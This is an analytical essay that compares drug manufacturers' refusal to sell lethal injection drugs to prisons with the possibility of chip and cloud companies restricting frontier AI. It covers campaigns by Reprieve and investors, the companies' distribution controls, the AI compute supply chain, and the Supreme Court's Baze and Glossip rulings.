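# Drug makers' refusal to supply executions as a precedent for chip and cloud companies restricting frontier AI

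## The question and the two supply chains

Lethal injection is the usual method of execution in the United States, and the drugs used are ordinary medicines. From about 2010, their manufacturers stopped selling them to prisons for executions, under pressure from campaigners, investors and European governments. In 2016 Pfizer joined more than twenty manufacturers that already refused. The refusals made the drugs hard to get but did not end the death penalty.

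AI has a supply chain too. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, buy or rent much of what they need from other firms, above all chips and the data centres that house them. Could people who want to slow or limit frontier AI enlist those firms as campaigners enlisted the drug makers? In both cases the pressure falls on an upstream supplier, a company that sells an input to whoever carries out the contested activity. That activity is execution in the drug makers' case, and for AI suppliers it may be training a frontier model or some particular use of one.

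Anyone who treats the drug makers' refusal as a precedent relies on four premises:

1. Campaigners, investors or governments can persuade upstream suppliers to refuse.
2. The suppliers can enforce their refusal, so that the product does not reach the same buyer by another route.
3. The buyer has no good substitute.
4. The state tolerates the refusal: it neither forces the supplier to sell nor punishes it for declining.

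If all four premises hold, the contested activity becomes slower, more expensive or impossible, even though it remains legal. The premises depend on one another. A manufacturer that sincerely refuses to supply executions but can't control its wholesalers hasn't kept its drug from prisons, because they can buy it from a wholesaler. Even a perfectly enforced refusal has little effect on a buyer who can get an equally good substitute. Substitutes are probably the hardest of the four to judge, because what counts as good enough depends on the buyer. A prison system may accept a drug that no anaesthetist would choose, and an AI developer may accept slower chips.

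The state has a different role in each case. Prisons are part of the government, so a drug maker that refused to supply them was refusing the state. Most frontier AI developers are private companies, and the government is usually a regulator or promoter of the industry rather than a party to the sale, though it is sometimes a customer.

### The drugs and the protocol

An execution protocol is a prison system's written procedure specifying the drugs, their doses and their order. Protocols vary from state to state. Most three-drug protocols start with an anaesthetic or sedative, then use a drug that paralyses the prisoner and finally one that stops the heart, according to *Lethal Injection*, an overview by the Death Penalty Information Center, an American organisation that tracks capital punishment. Protocols with one or two drugs typically kill with an overdose of the anaesthetic or sedative.

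The standard three-drug lethal injection began with sodium thiopental, a fast-acting barbiturate that depresses the central nervous system and, in the amounts prisons used, causes a deep, coma-like unconsciousness. A paralytic agent then stopped the muscles, including the diaphragm, so that breathing ceased. Finally, potassium chloride stopped the heart by interfering with the electrical signals that make it contract. The Supreme Court described the three drugs this way in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), a case about the drug Oklahoma chose when it could no longer get thiopental.

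Whether the prisoner suffers depends on the anaesthetic. If it fails, the paralytic can hide the prisoner's pain, a criticism that ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026) recounts. A prison that runs out of anaesthetic therefore cannot decently use only the other two drugs, and most of the supply trouble has concerned the anaesthetic.

Pentobarbital, another barbiturate, can replace thiopental in the sequence or kill on its own. Doctors use it to sedate patients, treat insomnia in the short term, prepare patients for anaesthesia and control certain severe seizures in an emergency. Vets use it to put animals down. An overdose can cause coma, suppressed breathing and circulatory collapse. The federal protocol and Tennessee's guidelines both call for 5 grams, whereas a patient would typically receive a fraction of a gram, as ABC News notes.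 In April 2026 the Justice Department directed the federal prison service to reinstate the federal protocol. Specialists disagree about what the prisoner feels. Some say the drug can flood the lungs with fluid and cause a feeling of suffocation, while others say a lethal dose causes unconsciousness first.

Midazolam is a weaker replacement. It belongs to the benzodiazepines, a different family of sedatives, and hospitals use it to make patients sleepy and relaxed before surgery. Fox News' *A closer look at midazolam and pentobarbital* explains that executions using midazolam need one or two further drugs to kill the prisoner. Midazolam is not approved as the sole anaesthetic for painful surgery. Above a certain dose, more of the drug has no further effect, and the lawyers in *Glossip* fought over whether this ceiling matters at the 500 milligrams that Oklahoma planned to inject.

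Prisons came to depend on medicines made for hospitals partly because of how the lethal injection protocol began. Human Rights Watch's *So Long as They Die* traces the three-drug sequence to an Oklahoma medical examiner who devised it in 1977 and had no expertise in pharmacology or anaesthesia. The sequence used existing types of medicine, and other states copied it. States had relied much less on outside suppliers for older methods. Government lawyers observed in a 2019 legal opinion, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ* (2019), that electric chairs and gas chambers exist only for executions, whereas the injected substances have other intended uses. A prison can build a gas chamber and keep it for decades, but it has to keep buying drugs from companies whose regular customers are hospitals.

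Those hospitals kept buying the drugs. *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe* (Rahman, 2026) reports that when Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit in November 2026, his lawyers compared what the state had paid for its pentobarbital with the price of the same drug sold to a hospital as medicine. The drug makers generally kept selling their products but imposed an end-use restriction, a seller's condition that a buyer may use a product for some purposes and not for others. To enforce it, they used distribution controls, which are contracts and delivery arrangements that keep wholesalers from passing a drug maker's product to prisons.

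A prison that cannot buy execution drugs from a manufacturer may turn to a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order outside the approval process for manufactured medicines. Many states also have a secrecy law that hides who supplies execution drugs, which shields the supplier from the kind of pressure that worked on the manufacturers. A prisoner who challenges an execution method under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, must identify a "known and available alternative", meaning a less painful method that the state could actually use. A drug that nobody will sell to the state may not count as available.

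### From chip-making machines to users

The most important input in the AI case is compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a stack in which models depend on compute, compute on chips, and chips on electricity and refined minerals. A firm is upstream of the firms it supplies with inputs and downstream of the firms it buys inputs from.

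Companies that build chip-making equipment are near the top of the chain. One of them, the Dutch firm ASML, makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls ASML a particularly clear chokepoint. Other firms, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, supply the machines for depositing, etching, cleaning and inspecting the layers of a chip. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan buy this equipment and make the chips. Further suppliers provide memory and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working unit.

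Chip designers are mostly separate from the companies that manufacture the chips. Nvidia and AMD design chips, have other companies' factories make them, and sell them under their own names, so a company commonly called a "chip maker" often owns no chip factory. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that, unlike ordinary processors, AI chips have thousands of small cores that work in parallel, which speeds up the matrix multiplications that AI models constantly perform.

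Most customers want the use of many thousands of chips at once, with power, cooling and fast connections, rather than the chips themselves. Compute providers are companies that rent out this compute on a large scale, usually cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) places them between the hardware and the AI firms in the supply chain. It also counts a technology company that uses its own data centres for its own models as a compute provider. Otherwise, a large developer could escape any rule by saying that it was not a customer.

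Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use compute to train models and then to deploy them. During training, a model learns from vast amounts of data, which sets the numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it behaves. Training is the most compute-intensive part of a model's development. In deployment, many copies of the finished model run at the same time to answer questions or carry out tasks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data and algorithms as the other two technical inputs to AI development, along with the skilled people who combine all three.

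Customers reach a finished model through the servers of a model host. The host is often the developer, but cloud companies also host models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists model deployment services among the products that cloud companies bundle with raw computing. Heim and colleagues use "compute provider" for a firm that rents out hardware for customers to use as they like, but not for one that offers access to a ready-made model, even if the same corporation does both. The users at the end of the chain include application builders, government departments and people typing into a chatbot. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without a host, because its developer has published the parameters.

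The AI supply chain is less tidy than this outline suggests. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, prefer to call it a network, because a company may be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. Google, for example, helps to design its own AI chips, rents out compute, trains frontier models and hosts them. If a firm like Google refused to supply frontier AI, it would partly be withholding chips and compute from itself. The drug case had no equivalent, since no prison system owned a pharmaceutical company.

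### What an AI supplier could refuse

"Cutting off AI" can mean three different things, and the drug case does not bear on them equally.

The equipment maker, the chip factory, the chip designer and the compute provider could each withhold compute for training a frontier model. Acting here is appealing because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, a seller can withhold hardware, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. The refusal also comes before the model exists. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a 2026 essay, goes much further and proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. That would be a withdrawal rather than an end-use restriction, because every customer would lose the product, whatever they wanted it for. The drug case has one rough parallel, since the only American maker of sodium thiopental eventually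 left the market for that drug entirely.

A company could instead refuse to host a finished model. The parameters would still exist, and the developer could look for another host or run the model on its own machines. In their examples of how compute providers might enforce rules, Heim and colleagues list declining to deploy a non-compliant model separately from restricting an unlicensed developer's access to compute.

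A supplier could also refuse a particular user or a particular use while still serving the same model to everyone else. Anthropic did something similar when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal targeting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026). To set such limits, a supplier has to know its customers. Know-your-customer checks, which banks already carry out, require a supplier to establish who its customers are and, in some schemes, what they use the product for.

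Refusing a particular user or use is the closest match to what the drug makers did. They kept selling pentobarbital to hospitals but refused to supply it to prisons for executions. A host that offers a model to the public but bars its use for weapons targeting is in much the same position.

Withholding training compute is somewhat similar, because a chip designer could in principle refuse frontier developers while still selling to weather forecasters and drug researchers. The resemblance weakens because every execution needs a fresh dose, so a lasting refusal affects a prison each time it plans one. A developer needs compute for a training run only until the run ends, and can then store and copy the resulting model indefinitely. A later refusal can therefore block only models that haven't yet been trained. Deployment is more like the drug case, since a model uses compute every time it answers.

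Someone who wants frontier training to stop is therefore asking chip and cloud companies to go further than the drug makers did. The drug makers kept a finished product from being used in executions, but they did not try to prevent anyone from developing a new one.

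## How drug makers came to refuse and how they enforced it

Campaigners tried to cut off execution drugs for most of a decade before they had much success. In 2001 Human Rights Watch told the McAlester Regional Health Center, an Oklahoma hospital, that it was indirectly helping to kill people. The hospital had been the state prison system's only source of potassium chloride for twenty years. Its chief executive, Joel Tate, ordered an immediate end to the sales, as Mother Jones' *Undercutting Executions* recounts.

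The manufacturers did much less. Abbott Laboratories, then the only supplier of sodium thiopental, said it had already asked prisons not to use the drug in executions. It said it couldn't do more because corrections officials bought thiopental as an ordinary anaesthetic. Baxter, which made the paralytic pancuronium bromide, said it could not know every use of its products. The activists wanted to make executions more complicated and perhaps more expensive. They told Mother Jones that the campaign would not end capital punishment.

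### Thiopental runs out

Hospira, by then the only American maker of thiopental, stopped production in August 2009 because one of its suppliers had stopped making a crucial ingredient, according to The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016). Campaigners did not cause the resulting shortage, but it later gave them an opportunity. Hospira planned to resume production at a plant in Italy, and in the meantime prisons looked for the drug abroad.

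Several of them found a seller in Britain. Arizona would not say where its drug came from until the eve of Jeffrey Landrigan's execution, when the state's attorney general disclosed that it was British. In London, Maya Foa of Reprieve, a human rights group that works for prisoners facing execution, searched medical and pharmaceutical directories for the seller. The company was Dream Pharma, essentially a one-man wholesaler at the back of a driving school, as Bonner (2013) reported for the news organisation ProPublica. Reprieve's founder, Clive Stafford Smith, who had spent years as a death penalty lawyer in the American South, wrote to the firm that it bore responsibility for the potential deaths of many people. Reprieve sent the letter to journalists with the firm's address and telephone number.

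In *Interview with Maya Foa (Reprieve)* (Harris, 2023), Foa said that Reprieve also took the British government to court to get an export control. Britain imposed one on thiopental at the end of November 2010. In April 2011 it added pancuronium bromide, potassium chloride and pentobarbital, and urged the European Commission to do the same for the whole EU (Dyer, 2011, *UK urges rest of Europe to also ban export of "execution drugs"*). Later that year, the EU changed its export rules to bar the sale of eight drugs, including thiopental and pentobarbital, for lethal injection, according to Fan's law review article, *The Supply-Side Attack on Lethal Injection and the Rise of Execution Secrecy*.

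Meanwhile, on 22 December 2010, the Italian parliament passed a motion requiring Hospira to ensure that the thiopental from its plant was used only for medical purposes and did not reach prisons, according to Bioscience Technology's *US company stops making key death penalty drug* (2011). The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement that opposes the death penalty, had also been talking to Hospira's Italian subsidiary.

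On 21 January 2011 Hospira announced that it would stop making thiopental. In a statement reproduced in Texas Death Penalty's *Hospira To Stop Manufacturing Sodium Thiopental* (2011), the company said it had never condoned the drug's use in executions, but Italy wanted it to control the product all the way to the final user. After talking to its wholesalers, Hospira concluded that it could not stop prisons from getting the drug and that the Italian authorities might hold it liable if they did, which it called "not a risk we are prepared to take".

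Hospira left the market because it couldn't give a guarantee, not simply to protest against executions, and hospitals lost the drug along with the prisons. The Italian campaigners had asked for less. Hands Off Cain's *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011) quotes the group's secretary, Sergio D'Elia, who would have settled for a medical-use clause in the sales contracts and a commitment to keep the Italian product out of prisons. Hospira may also have lost little by leaving, since Fan notes that most hospitals had already moved to other anaesthetics.

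Nebraska's prison pharmacy director wrote to colleagues in other states that she had to find thiopental "by any means available". She found Kayem, a small wholesaler in Mumbai that kept its drugs in two rooms without air conditioning. Reprieve alerted the press, Indian officials seized the company's sales records, and Kayem announced that it would stop selling to American prisons.

### From Lundbeck to Pfizer

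Oklahoma had already switched drugs. In December 2010 it became the first state to use pentobarbital in an execution, and others soon followed. Lundbeck, a Danish firm with about 6,000 employees, was the only company approved to sell injectable pentobarbital in the United States, which it sold as Nembutal.

Lundbeck objected immediately but said it could do little. It wrote to Oklahoma to protest but conceded that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that", as Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* reported. In March 2011 its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, told shareholders that Lundbeck had considered withdrawing the drug and that doctors had asked it not to, according to an Associated Press report carried by Death Penalty News (2011). That spring the company also dismissed the idea of making distributors sign agreements about who could have the drug. States executed about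 a dozen prisoners with pentobarbital early that year.

On 1 July 2011 Lundbeck reversed its position and announced that it would check every order and refuse prisons in states that carried out executions by lethal injection. Foa later called Lundbeck the first company to restrict such sales comprehensively. The restrictions stayed in place when Lundbeck sold its rights in the drug to the American manufacturer Akorn that December.

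Other companies took similar steps as prisons moved from drug to drug. In September 2012, the German company Fresenius Kabi announced measures to keep its anaesthetic propofol out of executions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's list of company statements. Two months earlier, Britain's business secretary, Vince Cable, had said he would restrict propofol exports, as RAPS's *As Death Penalty Opponents Target Drug Supply Regulations* (2012) reported. Hospira put controls on pancuronium bromide, potassium chloride and propofol in spring 2013. Par Pharmaceutical acted in 2014, after Indiana said it would use Par's anaesthetic Brevital, and Akorn restricted its midazolam in March 2015.

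Pfizer took on the problem when it bought Hospira in 2015. On 13 May 2016 it announced controls on seven products that prisons could use in executions. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reported that, after that announcement, all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had declared their opposition. Foa said in the Anchorage Daily News article *Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions* that states would now have to "go underground".

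The figure of 25 depends on which drugs count as potential execution drugs, and that changes whenever a prison system tries a new one. The Death Penalty Information Center's list includes companies that objected after Pfizer. Athenex objected in November 2017 after Arkansas obtained midazolam made by the company, and WG Critical Care objected in January 2023.

### The levers

Reprieve's most visible tactic was publicity. It issued a press release every time a state used Lundbeck's pentobarbital in an execution, and the company fell from 17th to 40th in an annual ranking of Denmark's best firms. In 2014, Reprieve publicly named Teva, a large supplier to Britain's National Health Service, as one of two manufacturers of paralytics that had no controls (Common Dreams, 2014). Reprieve named Teva because prisons might buy its drugs, though it was not certain that any had.

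Each refusal left fewer companies supplying prisons. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* warned the remaining companies that they could become the states' "go-to" suppliers, which would damage their reputations. The group offered them confidential advice on avoiding this. A company that was one of many possible suppliers in 2011 might have been one of a handful by 2014 without changing its own business.

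Texas officials saw the publicity as closer to a threat. A lawyer for the state's prison system accused Reprieve of "intimidation and commercial harassment" and predicted that it would end in violence against suppliers. She compared the group's methods to those of prison gangs, Fan writes. Stafford Smith published a rebuttal. The complaint is more convincing about the release of a one-man firm's telephone number than about press releases on Lundbeck, which had a communications department to respond to them.

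Investors gave the campaign a way to press large companies. The Danish pension fund Unipension sold its entire holding in Lundbeck in May 2011, citing the company's handling of pentobarbital among other reasons. ATP, a much bigger Danish fund, kept its shares and held talks. Foa told IPE, a magazine for pension funds, that the investors were "a crucial factor". Wiinberg said he had felt no pressure from shareholders (Gabbatt and Batty, 2011, *Danish firm Lundbeck to stop US jails using drug for lethal injections*). Lundbeck's investor relations officer told IPE that foreign investors had shown almost no interest, but acknowledged that the company took account of ATP and other pension funds. Wiinberg, as chief executive, had reason to deny that shareholders pushed him, and Foa, as a campaigner, had reason to say they did, so neither statement is strong evidence. Unipension's sale, less than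 two months before Lundbeck's reversal, is harder to dismiss.

In the United States the most active investor was the New York State pension fund, run by the state's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. It owned $14.5 million of Akorn stock and proposed a shareholder resolution calling for tighter controls on midazolam, as The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015) reported. Akorn did not restrict the drug until some months later, in the week it learned from court documents that Alabama planned to use it. Presumably the fund had made Akorn more willing to act, and the court documents then forced a decision. The fund also repeatedly raised financial and legal concerns with Pfizer, according to Reprieve's *Drug sales to American executioners blocked*.

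European funds also put pressure on American companies. Reprieve's *How investors can support affected pharmaceutical companies* (2016) credits a Danish doctors' pension fund with helping to change Hospira's position in 2013. The Dutch pension managers ABP and PGGM, together with the Dutch government, pressed Mylan, which made paralytics and had its headquarters in the Netherlands. In September 2015 Mylan said it would bar its distributors by contract from selling to states that carry out executions.

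Fear of lawsuits gave companies a reason to refuse that they could explain to shareholders. In January 2014 Ohio executed Dennis McGuire with midazolam and another Hospira drug, and he gasped and writhed for more than 20 minutes. His family sued Hospira. When DiNapoli praised Pfizer in 2016, he said that a company linked to a botched execution exposed itself to legal and financial damage.

European law affected only some of these companies. It was decisive for Hospira, because the new plant was in Italy, and it ended the supply of thiopental through Britain. It had little effect on Lundbeck's pentobarbital, because the drug's manufacturer and the supplier of its active ingredient were both in the United States. Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs*, argue that international norms against the death penalty entered American practice through the drug market. The later American refusals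 fit that argument only loosely. Par said it took no position on capital punishment, and an Akorn spokesman said the company respected "the will of the people" in states that used it. Both objected to the use of their own drugs in executions, saying that medicines are for helping patients.

Doctors pressed companies to stop supplying drugs for executions, but their own need for those drugs limited how companies could do it. In June 2011, more than 60 doctors published an open letter in *The Lancet* asking Lundbeck to act. Scrip's *Pancuronium pandemonium as doctors slam Hospira for execution injections* reported that another group criticised Hospira in January 2012 for supplying pancuronium bromide and called Lundbeck's response "truly exemplary". But doctors also used pentobarbital to treat patients with dangerous seizures. When Lundbeck surveyed more than 200 American doctors and pharmacists,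 90% said that losing Nembutal, its brand of pentobarbital, would compromise emergency treatment for some of these patients. Lundbeck therefore had to find a way to keep the drug from prisons while still supplying hospitals. The law journal article *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (2021) treats this as a conflict between two human rights responsibilities.

### What refusing cost

Drug makers had little commercial reason not to use these measures. Nembutal brought in less than 1% of Lundbeck's global sales, according to PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* (2011). Lundbeck gave up even less than that, because it kept its hospital sales. The United States carried out 98 executions in 1999, the recent peak. If each had used the 5 grams of pentobarbital in today's federal protocol, the year's demand would have been less than half a kilogram, excluding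 backup doses.

Dream Pharma, by contrast, had no public shareholders or famous brand to protect, and Bonner reported that sales to American prisons had suddenly made the tiny business more profitable. Accounts differ on how its part in the trade ended. Bonner writes that the firm shut down after the press coverage and that Reprieve then won the export ban. According to the ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug Seeking Behavior*, the firm supplied six states until Britain banned the sales. Foa, in a 2017 article, also credits the government with closing the route. If the ACLU and Foa are right, persuasion failed with the one supplier for which the trade was worth a lot, and it took a change in the law to stop it. On Bonner's account, publicity was enough, but it worked by driving the firm out of business rather than by changing its mind.

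Lundbeck's case shows that campaigners could persuade a supplier that disliked supplying executions and earned almost nothing from it, but not that they can persuade suppliers in general.

### Pressure or preference

The Supreme Court's majority in *Glossip* wrote that opponents of the death penalty had pressured drug makers into refusing to supply executions. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote that opinion, had also spoken of "guerrilla warfare against the death penalty", as quoted in The Intercept. The law professor Eric Berger notes that state officials have made the same complaint.

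Foa has herself used the phrase "guerilla warfare" to describe attacking a hard problem indirectly. But she does not accept that the companies had to be forced. She told Harris that they "never wanted" prisons to kill people with their drugs and didn't know what to do about it. At Lundbeck, she said, she proposed a distribution system using methods the industry already had. A communications official said the company couldn't do it, and Wiinberg asked why not.

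Good evidence supports the first half of Foa's account. Abbott had asked prisons not to use thiopental years before Reprieve's campaign existed, and in March 2010, before the Italian parliament became involved, Hospira made a statement about the drug's use in executions. Lundbeck also supported her claim about the missing method. A company representative credited Reprieve with pointing out ways to restrict distribution while keeping the drug available to patients, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lundbeck U-turn in execution drug row*.

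Objecting was easy, though, and for years most companies did little else. When Hospira stopped making thiopental in January 2011, it said it had never condoned the drug's use in executions, yet it put no controls on its pancuronium bromide or potassium chloride until 2013. Lundbeck considered and rejected agreements with distributors, then took up the idea three months later. Foa herself describes "a couple of months of us battling in the headlines" before Wiinberg agreed. The companies probably did dislike the trade, as she says, but this evidence suggests that Lundbeck and Hospira would have done little about it if campaigners and investors had left them alone.

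By the time Par and Akorn faced the problem, they could copy a working system and had seen what happened to companies that delayed, so it took less pressure to get them to refuse. By 2023, Foa counted more than 50 manufacturers she had worked with, and she described the controls as an industry standard.

### How distribution controls work

Drug companies already controlled the distribution of some medicines to keep out counterfeits, or to keep a drug that causes birth defects away from pregnant women. Keeping drugs from prisons that would use them in executions required the same kind of controls with a different list of forbidden buyers.

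A company first decides which products to restrict (Pfizer chose seven), then reduces the number of firms that can handle them. In the simplest and most common arrangement, the manufacturer sells only to selected wholesalers, who promise not to supply prisons or other wholesalers. The ban on selling to other wholesalers matters as much as the ban on selling to prisons, because a typical American drug may change hands several times and the manufacturer has no contract with the later buyers. Par wrote both conditions into its contracts with all its wholesalers. Pfizer required its distributors to certify that they would not resell to corrections departments, and said it would monitor them closely.

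Lundbeck went further and cut out ordinary distributors. Under the system described in its press release (Lundbeck, 2011), a single specialty pharmacy programme would supply all Nembutal by drop shipping, which means sending orders directly to customers rather than through a distributor's stock. Lundbeck itself would review every order before clearing it for shipment. Buyers also had to sign a form promising that the drug was for their own use and that they would not pass any on without Lundbeck's written permission.

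Lundbeck could exercise this kind of control much more easily than most manufacturers could have, because it was the only approved seller of a drug with modest sales. Checking each order is harder for a cheap generic that thousands of hospitals buy every week. This is probably one reason later companies preferred contracts with trusted wholesalers.

Companies also tried to recover drugs that prisons already had. In 2015, Akorn wrote to the attorneys general of every death penalty state, offering a full refund to any prison that returned its products. It added that using them in executions might violate the federal law on controlled substances. Prisons could decline a refund, and a few companies later went to court to get their drugs back.

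A complaint against Mylan led to something like a common standard. Bart Stapert, a Dutch lawyer, filed it in March 2015 with the Dutch government office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office's 2017 evaluation recommended that manufacturers add drugs to their restricted lists as new protocols emerge, and check sales data every month or two. It also recommended that they oppose secrecy laws and explain their position to officials in states that carry out executions (Foa, 2017, *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection*). The sales checks address a weakness of the earlier arrangements, which depended heavily on wholesalers keeping their word.

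### A vial's route to a hospital or a prison

In early 2011, before the new system, Lundbeck sold Nembutal through several distributors. They checked whether each customer had the federal and state licences required for controlled substances, but had no duty to ask what the drug was for. Hospitals had these licences, and a prison might too, because it needs medicines for sick inmates. Lundbeck could therefore say truthfully that it had never sold to a prison, even though its drug could reach one through a distributor.

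After July 2011, a specialty pharmacy kept Lundbeck's pentobarbital in stock until a hospital ordered it. The hospital signed a form, Lundbeck approved the order, and the pharmacy sent the drug directly to the hospital. If a prison in Texas had ordered it, Lundbeck would have refused. No independent distributor held stock that it could sell to someone else.

A hospital could still pass the drug on to a prison. The McAlester hospital supplied Oklahoma's executions for two decades, and only a signature on Lundbeck's form would stop another hospital from doing the same. During the shortage, California prison officials asked hospitals around the state for thiopental, without success.

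Lundbeck's rule left another gap, because it covered only prisons in states that executed people by injection. A prison elsewhere could still order pentobarbital for its patients and pass it on to one that was covered. Prison systems do share drugs. Arizona, for example, gave California 12 grams of thiopental from its own limited supply.

A drug sold through wholesalers, even trusted ones, can be diverted to executions at more points. Virginia obtained a paralytic and potassium chloride made by Mylan from Cardinal Health, a large wholesaler, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reiterate Opposition to Participating in Executions*. A wholesaler may also misjudge an order. McKesson, which had agreed with some manufacturers not to sell certain drugs for executions, supplied Arkansas with a Pfizer paralytic. It then accused the state's prison department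 of deliberately evading its policies by making the purchase look like one for medical use. Contracts with wholesalers offer limited protection when a buyer has a legitimate reason to order medicines and hides its plan to use them in executions.

A manufacturer outside the United States may know even less about where its drug has gone. The Swiss company Naari believed that a middleman named Chris Harris was sending its thiopental to Africa for medical use. Foa writes that he diverted it to Nebraska instead, and that Naari demanded it back.

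Controls also don't affect vials that a prison bought before they took effect. Texas disclosed in 2012 that it had enough pentobarbital for 23 executions. These drugs can last for more than a year, so a prison with a large stock has time to look for another source. Hospira acknowledged that it could not guarantee that prisons would never get its restricted drugs, because of older stock and resale on the grey market, outside a manufacturer's approved channels. Wiinberg had also said that Lundbeck was willing to try its system "even if we can't guarantee that it will necessarily work" (Death Penalty Information Center, 2011). Hospira had left the thiopental market because Italy wanted a guarantee, but Lundbeck made its drug in the United States, so it was free to use a system that might sometimes fail.

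## How courts treated the shortages and the drug makers' lawsuits

As manufacturers and wholesalers stopped supplying prisons, states switched to other drugs. Prisoners sued the states, arguing that the replacement drugs would cause pain the Eighth Amendment forbids. Later, a few companies sued states over drugs that prisons had obtained despite the controls. No one in either kind of case asked a judge to make a company sell.

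### The test before the shortages

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Baze v. Rees* (2008), when prisons could still buy thiopental. Kentucky prisoners challenged the three-drug protocol, which at least 30 of the 36 states with lethal injection then used. They accepted that a proper dose of thiopental would keep them from feeling the other two drugs, but feared that prison staff would inject it badly. They wanted Kentucky to use a single drug instead, with trained people monitoring the prisoner.

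Seven of the nine justices rejected the challenge, though they disagreed about why. Courts have since followed the opinion of Chief Justice John Roberts, which only two other justices joined. He required a prisoner to show that the state's method creates a substantial risk of severe pain, and that this risk is substantial compared with the "known and available alternatives". An alternative must be feasible, be readily implemented, and significantly reduce the risk.

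Roberts reasoned that because capital punishment is constitutional, there must be a constitutional way to carry it out. Every method carries some risk of pain, so banning all such risk would indirectly end the death penalty. But he also wrote that the protocol would carry an unacceptable risk of pain without a proper dose of thiopental, and that nobody disputed this. In a response to *Glossip* for the George Washington Law Review, Goldfarb (2015) points out that this sentence, taken alone, would seem to rule out what Oklahoma did later.

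In 2008, prisoners' duty to name an alternative method did not seem especially burdensome. According to Scheidegger (2015), in *A major setback for the antidemocratic war of attrition*, states had often answered a legal challenge by adopting the method their critics recommended. Scheidegger is a lawyer for the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which supported Oklahoma in *Glossip*. In 1992, lawyers for Robert Harris, a California prisoner, argued that the gas chamber was needlessly painful because lethal injection was available. They lost, but states that still used other methods then switched to injection. After *Baze*, many states similarly moved to a single dose of barbiturate, which they could do only while they could buy the drug.

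### How the claim failed in *Glossip*

Oklahoma first used midazolam in an execution in April 2014, when it gave Clayton Lockett 100 milligrams, then a paralytic and most of a dose of potassium chloride. A doctor had judged him unconscious, but he began to move and speak, and he died about 43 minutes after the first injection. State investigators mainly blamed the intravenous line, which had leaked the drugs into the surrounding tissue. Oklahoma then raised the midazolam dose to 500 milligrams and added checks on the line and on the prisoner's consciousness.

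Twenty-one prisoners sued. Four of them, including Richard Glossip and Charles Warner, asked for an order stopping their executions while the case continued. The trial judge heard 17 witnesses over three days in December 2014 and refused. The Supreme Court declined to postpone Warner's execution, and Oklahoma killed him on 15 January 2015. Eight days later the Court agreed to hear the other three prisoners' appeal.

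The prisoners had named thiopental as their alternative and later suggested pentobarbital. Everyone agreed that either drug would be preferable to midazolam, but the trial judge found that Oklahoma could get neither. The federal appeals court accepted that finding, and so did the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, on 29 June 2015. Justice Alito wrote that Oklahoma had made a good-faith effort to buy the drugs. The prisoners hardly contested this. They argued that they should not have to name an alternative, and the majority replied that *Baze* required one.

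Under the test, courts compare the risk of the state's method with the risk of another method the state could use, so a prisoner has to name one. The prisoners could not, and that was enough for their claim to fail, regardless of what midazolam might do to them.

The majority gave a second, independent reason for ruling against the prisoners. Oklahoma's expert had testified that 500 milligrams of midazolam would make it a "virtual certainty" that a prisoner would not feel the other drugs, and the prisoners' experts admitted that they had no scientific proof to the contrary. The trial judge believed Oklahoma's expert, and the majority saw no clear error in that. The prisoners would therefore have lost even if pentobarbital had been available to Oklahoma. The first reason applies more broadly as a precedent. Scheidegger notes that another judge who heard different evidence might reach a different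 conclusion about midazolam, whereas the duty to name an available alternative binds every lower court.

The availability of execution drugs varied by state. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in her dissent that neighbouring Texas and Missouri were still executing people with pentobarbital. This didn't help the prisoners in Oklahoma, because the majority considered only what Oklahoma itself could obtain.

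### What the Court tolerated

In *Glossip*, the majority let a state that had lost one drug switch to another, even a weaker one, without requiring it to wait until a better drug became available again. The shortages worked against the prisoners, because each manufacturer's refusal removed an alternative they might have named in court.

The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers were entitled to refuse, and no drug company was a party to the case. Alito described the campaign against the manufacturers at some length and plainly disapproved of it, but he did not order anyone to sell or say that refusing was unlawful. Sotomayor came closest to addressing the question when she called the companies' actions "wholly lawful", but she wrote this in passing and in dissent, so it does not bind other courts.

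*Glossip* is therefore weak authority on whether a supplier in any industry may refuse a customer. It is better evidence of how a court can make a refusal less effective without ordering the supplier to do anything. The majority relaxed its requirements for the state, which continued executions with an inferior drug.

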